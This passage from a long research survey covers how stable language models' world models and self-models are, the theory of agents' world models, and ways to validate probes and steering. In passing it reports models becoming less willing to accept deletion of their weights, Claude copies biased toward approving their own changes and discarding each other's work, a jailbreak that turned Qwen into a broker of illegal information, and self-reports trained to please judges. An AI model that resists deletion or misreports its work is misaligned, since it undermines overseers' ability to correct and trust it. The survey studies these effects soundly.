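Ding and colleagues reversed the shift in coding sessions with a reminder of about 78 tokens. But the reminder described the model as an AI without aesthetic preferences, which nearly supplies the answers that the judge scores highly. On tests of output format, an equally long exchange that did not mention the assistant's character worked just as well as the reminder.

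### Changing what "I" refers to

A prompt can also tell a model what to identify with. The online post *incoherent ai identities can also be stable* extends an earlier experiment on this. Each of five models received instructions that identified it with its weights, the current conversation, a character or one of several other things. The model then rated how much it would like to switch to each alternative. Some definitions contained deliberate contradictions, such as professing solidarity with other running copies while calling them strangers.

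Across 4,200 trials, every coherent definition received a higher average rating than its contradictory version. Yet models that had been given a contradictory self rated it, on average, above all the alternatives in 36 of 48 combinations of definition and alternatives. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for most of this, since they rated their assigned self highest in every combination. Claude Opus 4.6 usually identified the contradictions but sometimes defended them as "productive".

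These ratings are weak evidence of a self-model. Grok sometimes gave its assigned identity the top score because the wording matched its instructions, and a model can compare two texts without representing itself. The fine-tuning experiment by Hao and Ho is more informative, because models trained to identify with their weights became much less likely to accept the deletion of those weights.

Self-descriptions vary even when the prompt stays the same. de Lima Prestes (2026), in *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs*, collected 3,150 answers from five open models to 21 questions about themselves and judged their consistency "conditional and fragile". The answers were generally more consistent at low temperature. The variation shows that several self-descriptions were probable, but it doesn't show that the network's representation had changed.

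### Unstable self or stable repertoire

A character that changes with context could be an unstable self-model. It could also come from a stable ability to represent many characters and choose one that fits. The two readings predict different things:

| Question | Unstable self-model | Stable repertoire |
|---|---|---|
| What moves the character? | Length and irrelevant details | The content of the conversation |
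| What happens when the conversation returns to normal? | The change tends to persist | The assistant returns |
| Do the directions for characters last? | They change with context and training | They stay much the same |
| Do self-descriptions match behaviour? | They fall out of step | They follow the character being played |

The evidence on the first three questions mostly favours a stable repertoire. The latest message largely predicts the model's position on the assistant axis, and vectors from early pretraining still work in the finished model. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of illegal financial information. A series of ordinary how-to questions then brought it back to the assistant's range, where it refused the next harmful request about half the time. In another experiment, assigned characters faded over eight rounds, which fits the other reading better, but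 that experiment used a much older model.

A model's default character can change even if the repertoire of characters it can play is stable. Fine-tuning on insecure code changes the default character across many subjects, and an ordinary conversation does not reverse the change. Models can describe such fine-tuned habits, which suggests that their self-descriptions can update to reflect this kind of change.

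A model's descriptions of itself are not always accurate. When Qwen claimed to come from São Paulo, the claim was plausible for the economist it was portraying but false of Qwen. Whether Qwen still had an accurate self-model depends on whether it also represented the economist as a character played by an AI. Danilov and colleagues found some evidence that Gemma represents its characters this way. A feature that makes Gemma describe itself as artificial was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the assigned character. Nobody has checked whether such a feature stays active when steering or a long emotional conversation makes a model claim a human past.

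## Theory: when a model must represent its world, and why it may do so badly

The experiments described so far examined particular networks, but a mathematical proof can cover any system that performs well enough at certain tasks, whatever its design or training. The proofs make a fairly strong case that capable agents need world models, but they give much less reason to expect accurate self-models. Other theoretical work suggests why training can leave even a useful world model fragile.

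### Goals as bets

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have learned a world model if it can reach a wide enough range of distant goals. Richens and colleagues define a world model as the environment's transition probabilities, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.

They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent sees the current state, has at least two actions, and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of steps in the longest one. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.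 Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate *P̂* of each probability *P*, with

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof treats the agent's first action as a bet. Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. A researcher tells it to press a green or red button and then push the door 50 times. The robot meets its goal if it presses green and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it presses red and the door opens more than *k* times. It can't influence how often the door opens, so its best choice is the button for the more likely outcome.

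The researcher sets this goal for every *k* from 0 to 50. The door has a 45% chance of opening at most 14 times and a 57% chance of opening at most 15 times, so the best choice switches from red to green at *k* = 15. Dividing 15 by 50 gives 0.3, the door's true probability of opening. A robot with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because pressing the wrong button at *k* = 14 or *k* = 15 would reduce its chance of success by more than a tenth.

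The goal has depth 101, with one step for the button and two for each of the 50 pushes (getting to the door to push it, and the result). For *n* = 101, δ = 0.1 and *P* = 0.3, the bound is √(0.42/90), or about 0.068, so the researcher's estimate is guaranteed to be within seven percentage points of the true value, and in this example it is exact. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) would need goals of depth 901 for the same guarantee. Rare events are harder to estimate. If the door opened on 1% of pushes, the bound at depth 101 would be about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so even a good agent might not know whether the door ever opens.

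Real agents fail completely at some goals, which violates the assumption about δ. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error in the recovered probabilities still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

Language models also choose their words partly at random, which the original theorem excludes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly, provided δ is below one half. A limit on δ is necessary because a robot that chose its button by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, without any information about the door. The extended theorem also gives a weaker guarantee. For the sticky door with δ = 0.1, the bound rises from 0.068 to about 0.11.

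Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the limit on every failure with a limit on the average failure. This is more realistic, but longer goals no longer reduce the possible error to zero, and an error about as large as the average failure rate can remain. Nayebi also proves that when an agent sees only part of its environment, its memory must separate histories that lead to clearly different predictions. The distinction test measured something close to this in the Manhattan networks.

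### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues point out that they prove only that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, contains a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. For example, one can infer much of the street plan from the table of 600 first turns, but the program never consults that plan. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the agent has a world model as defined here.

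Ruling out a table takes a further argument about the agent's size, which the theorem does not contain. As Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent of limited size that can reach them all plausibly has to work out its answers instead of storing them. But the proof needs far fewer goals. With 20 states, five actions and 50 attempts, there are only about 100,000 bets of the kind set for the robot, and a computer could store a policy for each.

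The theorem also gives no guarantee for agents whose goals all end with their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices don't reveal even rough transition probabilities, because the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. This limit matters for language models, which learn mostly by predicting the next token. Still, a model may represent its world even when it doesn't need to, as Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board shows.

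The theorem also does not cover all changes to the environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt had already proved that an agent which copes with a wide enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model. Coping with these changes takes more knowledge than reaching many goals in one fixed environment. Suppose a switch lights two lamps at once, because the first lamp passes power to the second. An agent can plan knowing only that both lamps light up, but to predict what happens when someone removes a lamp, it must know which one powers the other. So success at many tasks in an unchanged city is weaker evidence than it might seem of what an agent will do after a road closure.

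Finally, Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that make no difference to any of its goals. For the same reason, such theorems guarantee nothing about an agent's knowledge of itself unless its goals depend on that knowledge.

### Whether coding agents meet the premise

When Richens and colleagues published their theorem in 2025, few language-model agents could work reliably through long tasks, but that has changed. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a popular set of tools for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. They translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, had estimated that a small team of engineers would need a year. The translation is now in use, as Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside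 Anthropic's Claude Code program.

The project easily meets the depth requirement, and one incident resembles the theorem's bets. A copy of Claude that could see only a proposed change predicted that the program would free a piece of memory while another component was still using it, and that the component would later free it again. The code had compiled without errors, so to predict this fault the copy had to work out a sequence of events that had not yet occurred.

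In other respects, the project is far from meeting the theorem's premise. The theorem requires bounded failure over a whole family of goals, and one successful project is little evidence of the failure rate on others. The theorem's agent also has to commit before it sees any results, whereas Claude could try something, run a test suite with about a million checks, and repair what failed. An agent with plenty of feedback can make a lot of progress by correcting mistakes it did not predict. The old code also specified what the new code should do.

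It is unclear, too, what should count as the agent. Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the work and had Claude change its procedure when something went wrong. Early on, several copies of Claude interfered with one another by using commands that hid or discarded uncommitted work, and Sumner had them stop using those commands. If the theorem applied, it would show that the world model is in the whole system of models, tests and supervisor. The Bun rewrite makes it more plausible that current models represent how software behaves, but it does not meet the conditions of the proof. A closer match would be an agent that had to bet, before running anything, on whether each of many changes would break more than *k* tests.

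### A shortcut that works until the count is unfamiliar

Even when a task requires tracking a state, a transformer may do so by an unexpected method. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied how networks with few layers imitate finite automata, the systems of states and moves used earlier to describe a street. One of its simplest examples is parity, which is whether the number of ones so far in a sequence of zeros and ones is odd or even.

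| Token | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, updated at each step | odd | odd | even | odd |
| Number of ones so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The obvious method follows the second row of the table, storing one bit and flipping it at every 1, so a sequence of 100 tokens takes 100 consecutive steps. A one-layer transformer can't do this, but it can follow the third row. Attention adds up all the ones at once, and the rest of the layer converts the total into "odd" or "even". Liu and colleagues call such a method a *shortcut*, meaning one that needs far fewer layers than the automaton needs steps.

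Liu and colleagues prove that every finite automaton has an exact shortcut, whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. The network first works out the combined effect of each pair of neighbouring moves, then of each pair of pairs, and so on, so 64 moves take six rounds. For a street where a move off the end does nothing, two layers are enough, however long the street or the trip.

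They then trained small transformers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 tokens. For every automaton, the best network from 20 training runs got more than 99% of states right on new sequences of the same kind, but training was often unstable. The networks could not have memorised the answers, because they saw at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible.

Counting the ones to find parity can fail because the network has to learn from examples which counts are odd, and a sequence of 100 tokens has 101 possible counts. If zeros and ones are equally common in training, the chance that such a sequence contains 80 or more ones is about 6 in 10 billion, so the network is unlikely to be trained on a count such as 83 and may misclassify it. As expected, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when ones were more or less common than in training, and fell sharply on longer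 sequences. Recurrent networks, which update a running state at each token, stayed perfectly accurate on both tests.

In the terms used here, this is a failure of the representation. The network represents a count that happens to determine the parity on familiar inputs but stops being useful on unfamiliar ones, even though the rules of the task are the same. This failure also explains how a model can be almost perfect on ordinary tests and still fail on inputs that look no harder to a person.

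Liu and colleagues also found that transformers generalised to unfamiliar counts and lengths when trained to write down the state after each token, with a bias towards recent tokens. Reasoning models that write out intermediate steps could track state in a similar way, though they may not do so. Not all transformers rely on shortcuts of this kind. The Manhattan random-walk network carried the taxi's position forward from its own recent record, and its errors came partly from interference and a weak position signal.

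### Two networks that draw the same skull

A shortcut concerns how a network computes one state. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader hypothesis, that ordinary training tends to produce badly organised knowledge throughout a network, with representations that are fractured and entangled. A representation is *fractured* if the network has several disconnected mechanisms for one concept, such as one way of adding for pencils and another for chickens. It is *entangled* if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing a person's hair colour in a picture also changes the trees behind them.

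Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's position and giving its colour. Researchers can also display each neuron's response as a picture, which lets them see how the network builds up the image. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing which of 15 variants to keep. Kumar and colleagues took a second network with the same architecture, started it from random weights, and trained it to draw the same skull using gradient descent, the standard training method.

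The two pictures look identical, but the networks are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and both halves of the skull depend on the same neurons. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of disordered patterns. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network such changes distort the picture without any sensible pattern. Kumar and colleagues also found this disorder when they changed the weights together in random directions, so it did not come from looking at individual neurons. They found similar contrasts for two other images.

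This is convincing evidence that very differently organised networks can produce identical output. It is less certain that gradient descent causes the difference. Picbreeder's users found symmetry long before they found a skull, and the later images inherited it. The users also chose among random variations for many generations, which may have favoured networks whose variations looked sensible. The network trained by gradient descent was trained on only one image, which it could reproduce without a general representation of symmetry. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might unify the representation, but they did not test this.

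The evidence for language models is only indirect. In three trials of each version, GPT-3 always added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly and always got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this error. GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but failed to do the same with the words in a sentence. Such failures fit the hypothesis, but they would also occur if the model had a single sound mechanism that it didn't always use. For example, GPT-4o may have changed "am" to "are" in the sentence because it had just changed "I" to "you" and its tendency to write grammatically overrode the instruction.

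Kumar and colleagues also reinterpret findings from inside networks, including the local rules in Othello-GPT and the rough estimates that a Claude model combines when adding 36 and 59. But the Othello results showed that many local rules can contribute to one shared representation of the board. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) comes closer to testing fracture. It reports that models can keep knowledge in separate compartments when the training data present one concept in several forms, such as the same facts in English and Swahili.

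However, the single swap of "France" for "China" changed several of Claude's answers at once, which points to a shared representation. Language models may well be unified for common concepts and fractured for rare ones, where Kumar and colleagues expect the damage to be worst. One could test this directly by disabling the mechanism a model uses to add pencils, then checking whether it can still add chickens and whether unrelated abilities suffer.

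### Why self-reports may copy human text

The theorems suggest a reason to distrust models' reports about their own states. Training shapes whatever in a model affects its score, and whether such a report is true seldom affects the score.

In pretraining, honesty about internal states can even increase a model's loss. Suppose the training text contains many replies to "How are you?", of which 80% are "fine" and 20% "tired". A model that always assigns these probabilities has an average loss of −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50. Suppose a second model is in some internal state of strain a quarter of the time, unrelated to how the writer felt. It gives "tired" a probability of 60% when strained and about 7% otherwise, which still averages 20%, but its average loss is about 0.66. It predicts the text worse because its words carry information about its own state, so pretraining would push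 it towards the first model's behavior.

Later training rewards answers that people or other models judge to be good. The judges usually see only the text, so a true report and a false one with the same wording get the same reward. If the preferred answer is "As an AI, I don't have feelings", the model can learn to write it regardless of its activations. A model's reports about itself can therefore imitate human writing or match the developer's preferred description of an assistant, whether or not they are true. We would expect such training to allow claims like Gemini's that it had read its poem aloud several times.

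The argument is much weaker for reports that someone can check. A developer who rewards a model for saying "I don't know" when its answer would have been wrong is rewarding a form of self-knowledge. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, a choice with the same structure as the robot's bet on the door. If a model did nearly as well as possible in many such games, with teammates of varying ability, its choices would have to reveal roughly how likely it was to be right. Training on checkable questions did improve self-prediction in the experiments by Binder, Zeng and Geiping, although much of the gain may not have come from privileged access.

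A model may also have an ability that its training doesn't directly reward. Networks learn some features as by-products, as the Othello network did when it tracked squares that had no bearing on the next move. Claude models detected injected concepts only after assistant training, which presumably includes no such injections, so the ability probably arose from something else that the training rewards. Still, the argument gives a reason not to assume that a fluent report is true without separately checking the state it describes.

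Longer tasks might supply some of the missing reward, since an agent that knows when its own work is likely to be wrong can check it before going on. Developers can get the same benefit from outside the model. In the Bun project, Sumner thought the copy of Claude that had written a change was biased towards getting it accepted, so at least two other copies reviewed each change without seeing the writer's reasoning. The project could therefore succeed even if the copies writing the code judged their own work badly.

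## How to test whether a representation is robust

When researchers find a representation in a model, they know only that it works on the examples they used to find it. Checking whether it works on other examples takes several tests, and the order matters. For example, researchers can learn little from a failed edit unless they have first checked that the probe that supplied its direction works on that kind of text.

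| Step | What researchers do | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Name the model, the domain and the property, and say whether the model uses it | No possible result would contradict it |
| 2. Choose changes | Pick some that leave the state alone and some that alter it | People who know the domain can't agree which are which |
| 3. Test the readout | Run the probe on forms of input that were not in its training data | It does no better than simple baselines, or misses real changes of state |
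| 4. Edit the representation | Compare the edit with random edits of equal size | Random edits work about as often |
| 5. Compare histories | Reach the same state by different routes | The model treats one state as two, or two states as one |
| 6. Retrain on a new task | Check whether the model's guesses on new inputs depend on the state | They depend on something else |
| 7. Locate the failure | Retrain the probe on the changed inputs and check the model's own answers | Both fail on the same inputs |

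### A claim that could turn out false

The delivery firm's claim that its model "knows where the van is" is too vague to test. A testable version is that when the model reads English directions of up to 40 moves, its activations at layer 20 encode the van's street, and the model uses this encoding to choose the next turn. Failure on German directions would not refute this claim, because it covers only English. Showing that the activations encode the street requires different evidence from showing that the model uses the encoding.

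*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims into three levels. Probes support claims at the first level, and edits to activations support claims at the second. Claims at the third level are about what the model would have done on one particular ride if its activations had been different, which an accident investigator would want to know. Neither a probe nor the average effect of an edit can show that.

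Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. An audit of 30 papers gave the same result, but its coders read only titles and abstracts, where such a section would not appear. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, what strategy supports it and what it assumes. They also want authors to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

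Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* applies a longer checklist to Othello-GPT and calls the term "world model" a case of "interpretive inflation", meaning that the label implies more than the evidence supports. It usefully identifies missing tests, such as varying the strength of the edits and measuring their side effects. But a checklist can be filled in wrongly, and the *Case Study* credits Li and colleagues with finding a linear representation of the board, when their linear probes had failed.

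### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

Rewording the directions or adding small talk should not change the location the probe gives for the van, but replacing a single "left" with "right" should. A test needs both kinds of change, because a probe that always output "Quay Street" would also be stable under rewording.

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested whether a probe could detect how words were paired, rather than just which words appeared. Each prompt listed eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. The researchers kept the list fixed and changed only the noun in the question. A probe that detected only which words were present, or which came last, would have been right one time in eight. Their probe was right about half the time on average, so it was detecting something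 about the pairing.

A fair test also depends on how large the changes are. Haller and colleagues put all their altered statements on one scale using *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. For OLMo, whose training data is public, they confirmed that high-perplexity statements contained word sequences that were rarer in that data. But perplexity doesn't measure whether a change has destroyed information, so people should also try the task on the changed text. If careful readers can still work out the van's street from 98% of the reworded directions, a large fall in the probe's accuracy needs an explanation other than lost information.

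### Testing the readout

All versions of one ride should stay together, in either the probe's training data or its test data. Otherwise the probe may score well on a ride only because it was trained on another wording of it. When *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) grouped its examples this way, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points, so this leakage had not caused its results.

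The probe also needs a baseline that could embarrass it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparently meaningful brain activity, because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. The paper recommends running the same analysis on many networks with randomised weights. If *k* of *B* such networks score at least as well as the real one, then

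*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

With 100 randomised networks, none of which matches the real one, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applied this test to place names in a small model, Pythia-160m. The model's word vectors alone predicted coordinates with an *R*² of about 0.45, and randomised layers reduced this to about 0.38. The trained layers did only slightly better than the randomised ones, though the difference was statistically significant by the end of the network. In a test of sentiment in another model, BERT, probes on every layer beat guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on randomised networks.

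ProbeDrift, a software library released with *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026), automates part of this work for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. It trains each probe on data at five distances from the test data, from the same dataset to a single dataset for a different task. A score of 0 means chance, and 1 means a perfect ranking of answers from least to most reliable. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 when trained on the same dataset, 0.46 at the next distance and between 0.26 and 0.35 at greater distances.

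The probability Llama assigned to its own answer, which required no training, scored 0.57, so the probe did better only on familiar data. Linear probes retrained on each kind of data still did well, which suggests that the information was still present. Stacey and colleagues also found that 54% of the earlier papers they surveyed had tested only one kind of change.

### What to compare an edit with

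Beating random edits is necessary but weak evidence that a representation is robust. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction the model uses, and vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared 320 random directions with a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy in a Qwen model. They scaled each direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The steering vector had a larger effect than all 320 random directions. They then built 320 more directions from the vector's own example pairs, choosing at random whether to swap the two members of each pair. Four of these had a larger effect than the real vector, so it failed the test they had set in advance. But all four pointed in much the same direction as the real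 vector, with cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93. Comparing a vector with controls this similar can't show that the vector is special, so researchers should report how similar their controls are to the vector.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports a clearer result, with an average effect of 0.124 for its steering vectors and close to zero for three kinds of control, including one matched for disruption. Averages make the vectors look somewhat better than they are, because random directions increase a behaviour about as often as they decrease it, so their effects cancel out. Counting how often a single control does as well as the real steering vector is more informative.

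An edit can also change a model's answer without changing the state it computes from. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained language models to write down a state after each move, then edited the model's internal version of the state but not the written one. In two versions of the task, a Qwen model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same number of dimensions. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match. The delivery firm could run a similar test by changing the van's location to Mill Lane inside the model and asking for directions to several destinations. Each set of directions should be correct for a van in Mill Lane.

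The size of an edit also matters. In two ordinary language tasks, Shih and colleagues found that successful steering vectors were 26 and 77 times as large as the change that normally occurs in the activations, and had little effect at the normal size. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that even modest edits can produce activations that never occur naturally. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius *r*. Taking the first coordinate from the point (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the circle because it is *r*√2 from the centre. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it may also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and the edit would then succeed for a reason unrelated to how the model usually works.

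A control can overturn an apparently strong case for a representation. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied a group of attention heads that a Qwen model needed for adding and subtracting times. Restoring the leading head's activations repaired 82% of the damage from switching the group off. Moving its activations from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt also raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21. But a control with no change of operation raised the corresponding score by 1.34, so the head was carrying general context rather than the instruction to add.

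Steps 5 and 6 use the compression and detour tests from the taxi networks and the inductive-bias test from the planet experiments. These steps come late because a poor score on any of the tests could have several causes, which the earlier steps help distinguish.

### An invented case: the van after rewording

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the firm's probe identifies the van's street correctly on 95% of ordinary rides, but on only 70% after the researchers reword the driving directions. On the reworded rides, they then edit the model's representation of the van's position, using directions in activation space that they found with the original wording. The model gives the turn that would be right from the new street in 90 of 100 rides, compared with 8 of 100 after random edits of equal size.

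The difference between the edits is 82 percentage points, with a 95% interval of

0.82 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/100 + 0.08 × 0.92/100) = 0.82 ± 0.08,

or 74 to 90 points. The model's later layers therefore still respond to the original position code when the wording changes.

The firm can say that the model still uses the position code, but not yet that the code is correct or that only the probe has failed. The edit replaces whatever position the model had encoded, so it would work just as well if the model had misunderstood the new wording and put the van in the wrong street.

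The next test is to retrain the probe on reworded rides, which takes little work, and to compare its readings with the turns the model makes without any edits.

| Retrained probe | Model's own turns | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| About 95% correct | About 95% correct | Readout: the old probe depended on the wording |
| About 70% correct | About 95% correct | Readout: the position is in a form or layer that the new probe can't read |
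| About 95% correct | About 70% correct | Use: the correct street has too little influence on the answer |
| About 70% correct | About 70% correct, with errors on the same rides | Representation: the model has the wrong street |

The last diagnosis is much stronger if the errors match in detail. For example, if the probe decodes the model's location as Mill Lane, and the model's wrong turn would have been correct from there, a faulty probe is an unlikely explanation.

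Ravulapalli and colleagues found that models sometimes failed to use information they represented in a paired-word task. When models answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the correct word about 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight words. Editing the activations towards the probe's reading raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average. Random edits of the same size repaired only 2% to 18% of errors. But the probe did not recover the correct word in most of the failures, so many of them probably had another cause.

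The opposite of the van case also occurs. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) found features in the small model GPT-2 that tracked which person in a sentence would receive an object. After rewording, the features still responded to the right names but had much less effect on the model's answer. A probe that still works after rewording therefore doesn't guarantee that the model still uses the information the probe detects, so researchers need to repeat the edits on the reworded text.

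### An invented case: reports of injected thoughts

Suppose a model reports an unusual thought in 40 of 100 trials with concept injection, 2 of 100 sham trials and 36 of 100 trials with matched odd inputs (these numbers are also invented). Like the "gaslight" trials described earlier, the odd inputs include the concept in the text without injecting it.

Injections and sham trials differ by 38 points, with an interval of 28 to 48. The prompts are identical, so the injections must have caused the extra reports. But the comparison with odd inputs gives

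0.40 − 0.36 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.36 × 0.64/100) = 0.04 ± 0.13,

or −9 to 17 points. The data are compatible with no difference at all. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of four points, the researchers would need about 2,300 trials of each kind.

The model evidently responds to something odd, but it responds almost as often to odd text, where any reader could see the oddness. An injection may make the activations resemble those for odd text, and the model may then react as it would to that text, without representing anything about its own state. A larger sample alone would not settle whether it represents its own state, because a reliable four-point difference could arise from injections that were slightly stronger than the odd inputs.

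The result does not rule out access to internal states either, because a model with perfect access would report an unusually active concept no matter what activated it.

A better next test would separate the state from what an outsider can infer. Researchers could measure how active the concept is in the tested model as it processes many odd texts, then choose pairs of texts that differ in this measurement but that an outside model rates as equally odd. For a fair comparison, the outside model should first learn from examples of the tested model's reports. If the tested model's reports follow the measurement within these pairs, they contain information that the outside model could not get from the text. If they don't, the result is evidence against privileged access.

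### Who decides what the true state is

A van's location can be checked against a street map, but there is no comparable reference for whether a long summary is accurate or a user is upset, so the result can depend on the choice of judge. Stacey and colleagues tested the middle-layer probe on long answers, using two measures of correctness. With AlignScore, a program that checks factual consistency, the probe's score fell from 0.32 on familiar data to 0.03 at the next distance, keeping 9% of its performance. With a language model as the judge, the score fell from 0.33 to 0.14, keeping 42%.

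Errors in the labels also limit the score a probe can reach. If a judge mislabels 10% of yes-or-no cases at random, a perfect probe will appear to be 90% accurate. Researchers should therefore check an automatic judge against human ratings before using it. Luo and colleagues compared theirs with three human raters. It failed the check, so they treated the results that relied on it as descriptive only.

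Where people disagree, researchers should state whose judgement the representation is supposed to match. They can also put a small problem with a known answer inside an open-ended setting, such as a long conversation that mentions where someone left their keys. Success on that problem supports a claim about tracking objects, but not about understanding conversations in general.

### Setting thresholds in advance

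Researchers who choose a threshold after seeing the results can make almost any representation look robust or fragile. Writing down the threshold first helps only if the claim can fail. Munigety, for example, registered the hypothesis that certain features might be necessary for the answer, contribute to it or have no effect, which covers every possible result.

A test must also be possible to pass. Luo and colleagues required *p* below 0.01 against three kinds of control, which meant multiplying the smallest *p* by three. With 100 control directions of each kind, the lowest possible result was 3/101, or about 0.03, so even a perfect steering vector would have failed. They calculated that they needed at least 299 directions of each kind and used 320. They also ran a version of the test on a steering vector that switches English to French. It passed in both models they tried, which made the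 sycophancy vector's failure more informative.

Accurate models pose a different problem because they make too few errors to study. Ravulapalli and colleagues decided beforehand to report how often a probe was right about a model's errors only if they expected at least 30 errors in the test data. Two of their 16 models fell below that minimum, and leaving them out was better than counting them for or against the claim.

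The right threshold depends on what people will use the representation for. Munigety assumed that a missed error in a customer-service email costs $50 and a false alarm $0.42. An alarm is worth raising under those assumptions when the chance of an error exceeds 0.42/(50 + 0.42), or about 0.8%. A researcher claiming that a model has a map would need much stronger evidence.

### Testing closed models

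Outsiders who can't probe or edit a closed model can still narrow down the cause of a wrong answer by supplying the state in the prompt. If telling the model that the van is in Quay Street corrects the next turn it gives, the model can plan from a known position, and the error came from working out or retrieving that position. If the turn is still wrong, the error is probably in the planning. Outsiders can also compare the model's answers for different routes to the same street.

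Some companies let users see the probabilities of possible answers. These are a more sensitive measure than the answers themselves, but they can exaggerate the damage to a representation. In Llama-3.1-8B, Haller and colleagues found that the model's own probability that a statement was true became unreliable faster than their probes did as the text grew stranger.

Testing an open model in place of a closed one is risky because the two may respond differently. Shih and colleagues found that a Llama model responded selectively to the steering vector for its task, while a Qwen model also responded to several other structured directions of the same size. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes several ways mechanisms might correspond between models, but researchers still have to check whether they do in a given case. It would be better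 to test the closed model itself, with outsiders choosing the changes, controls and thresholds, and the developer running the tests and publishing every result.
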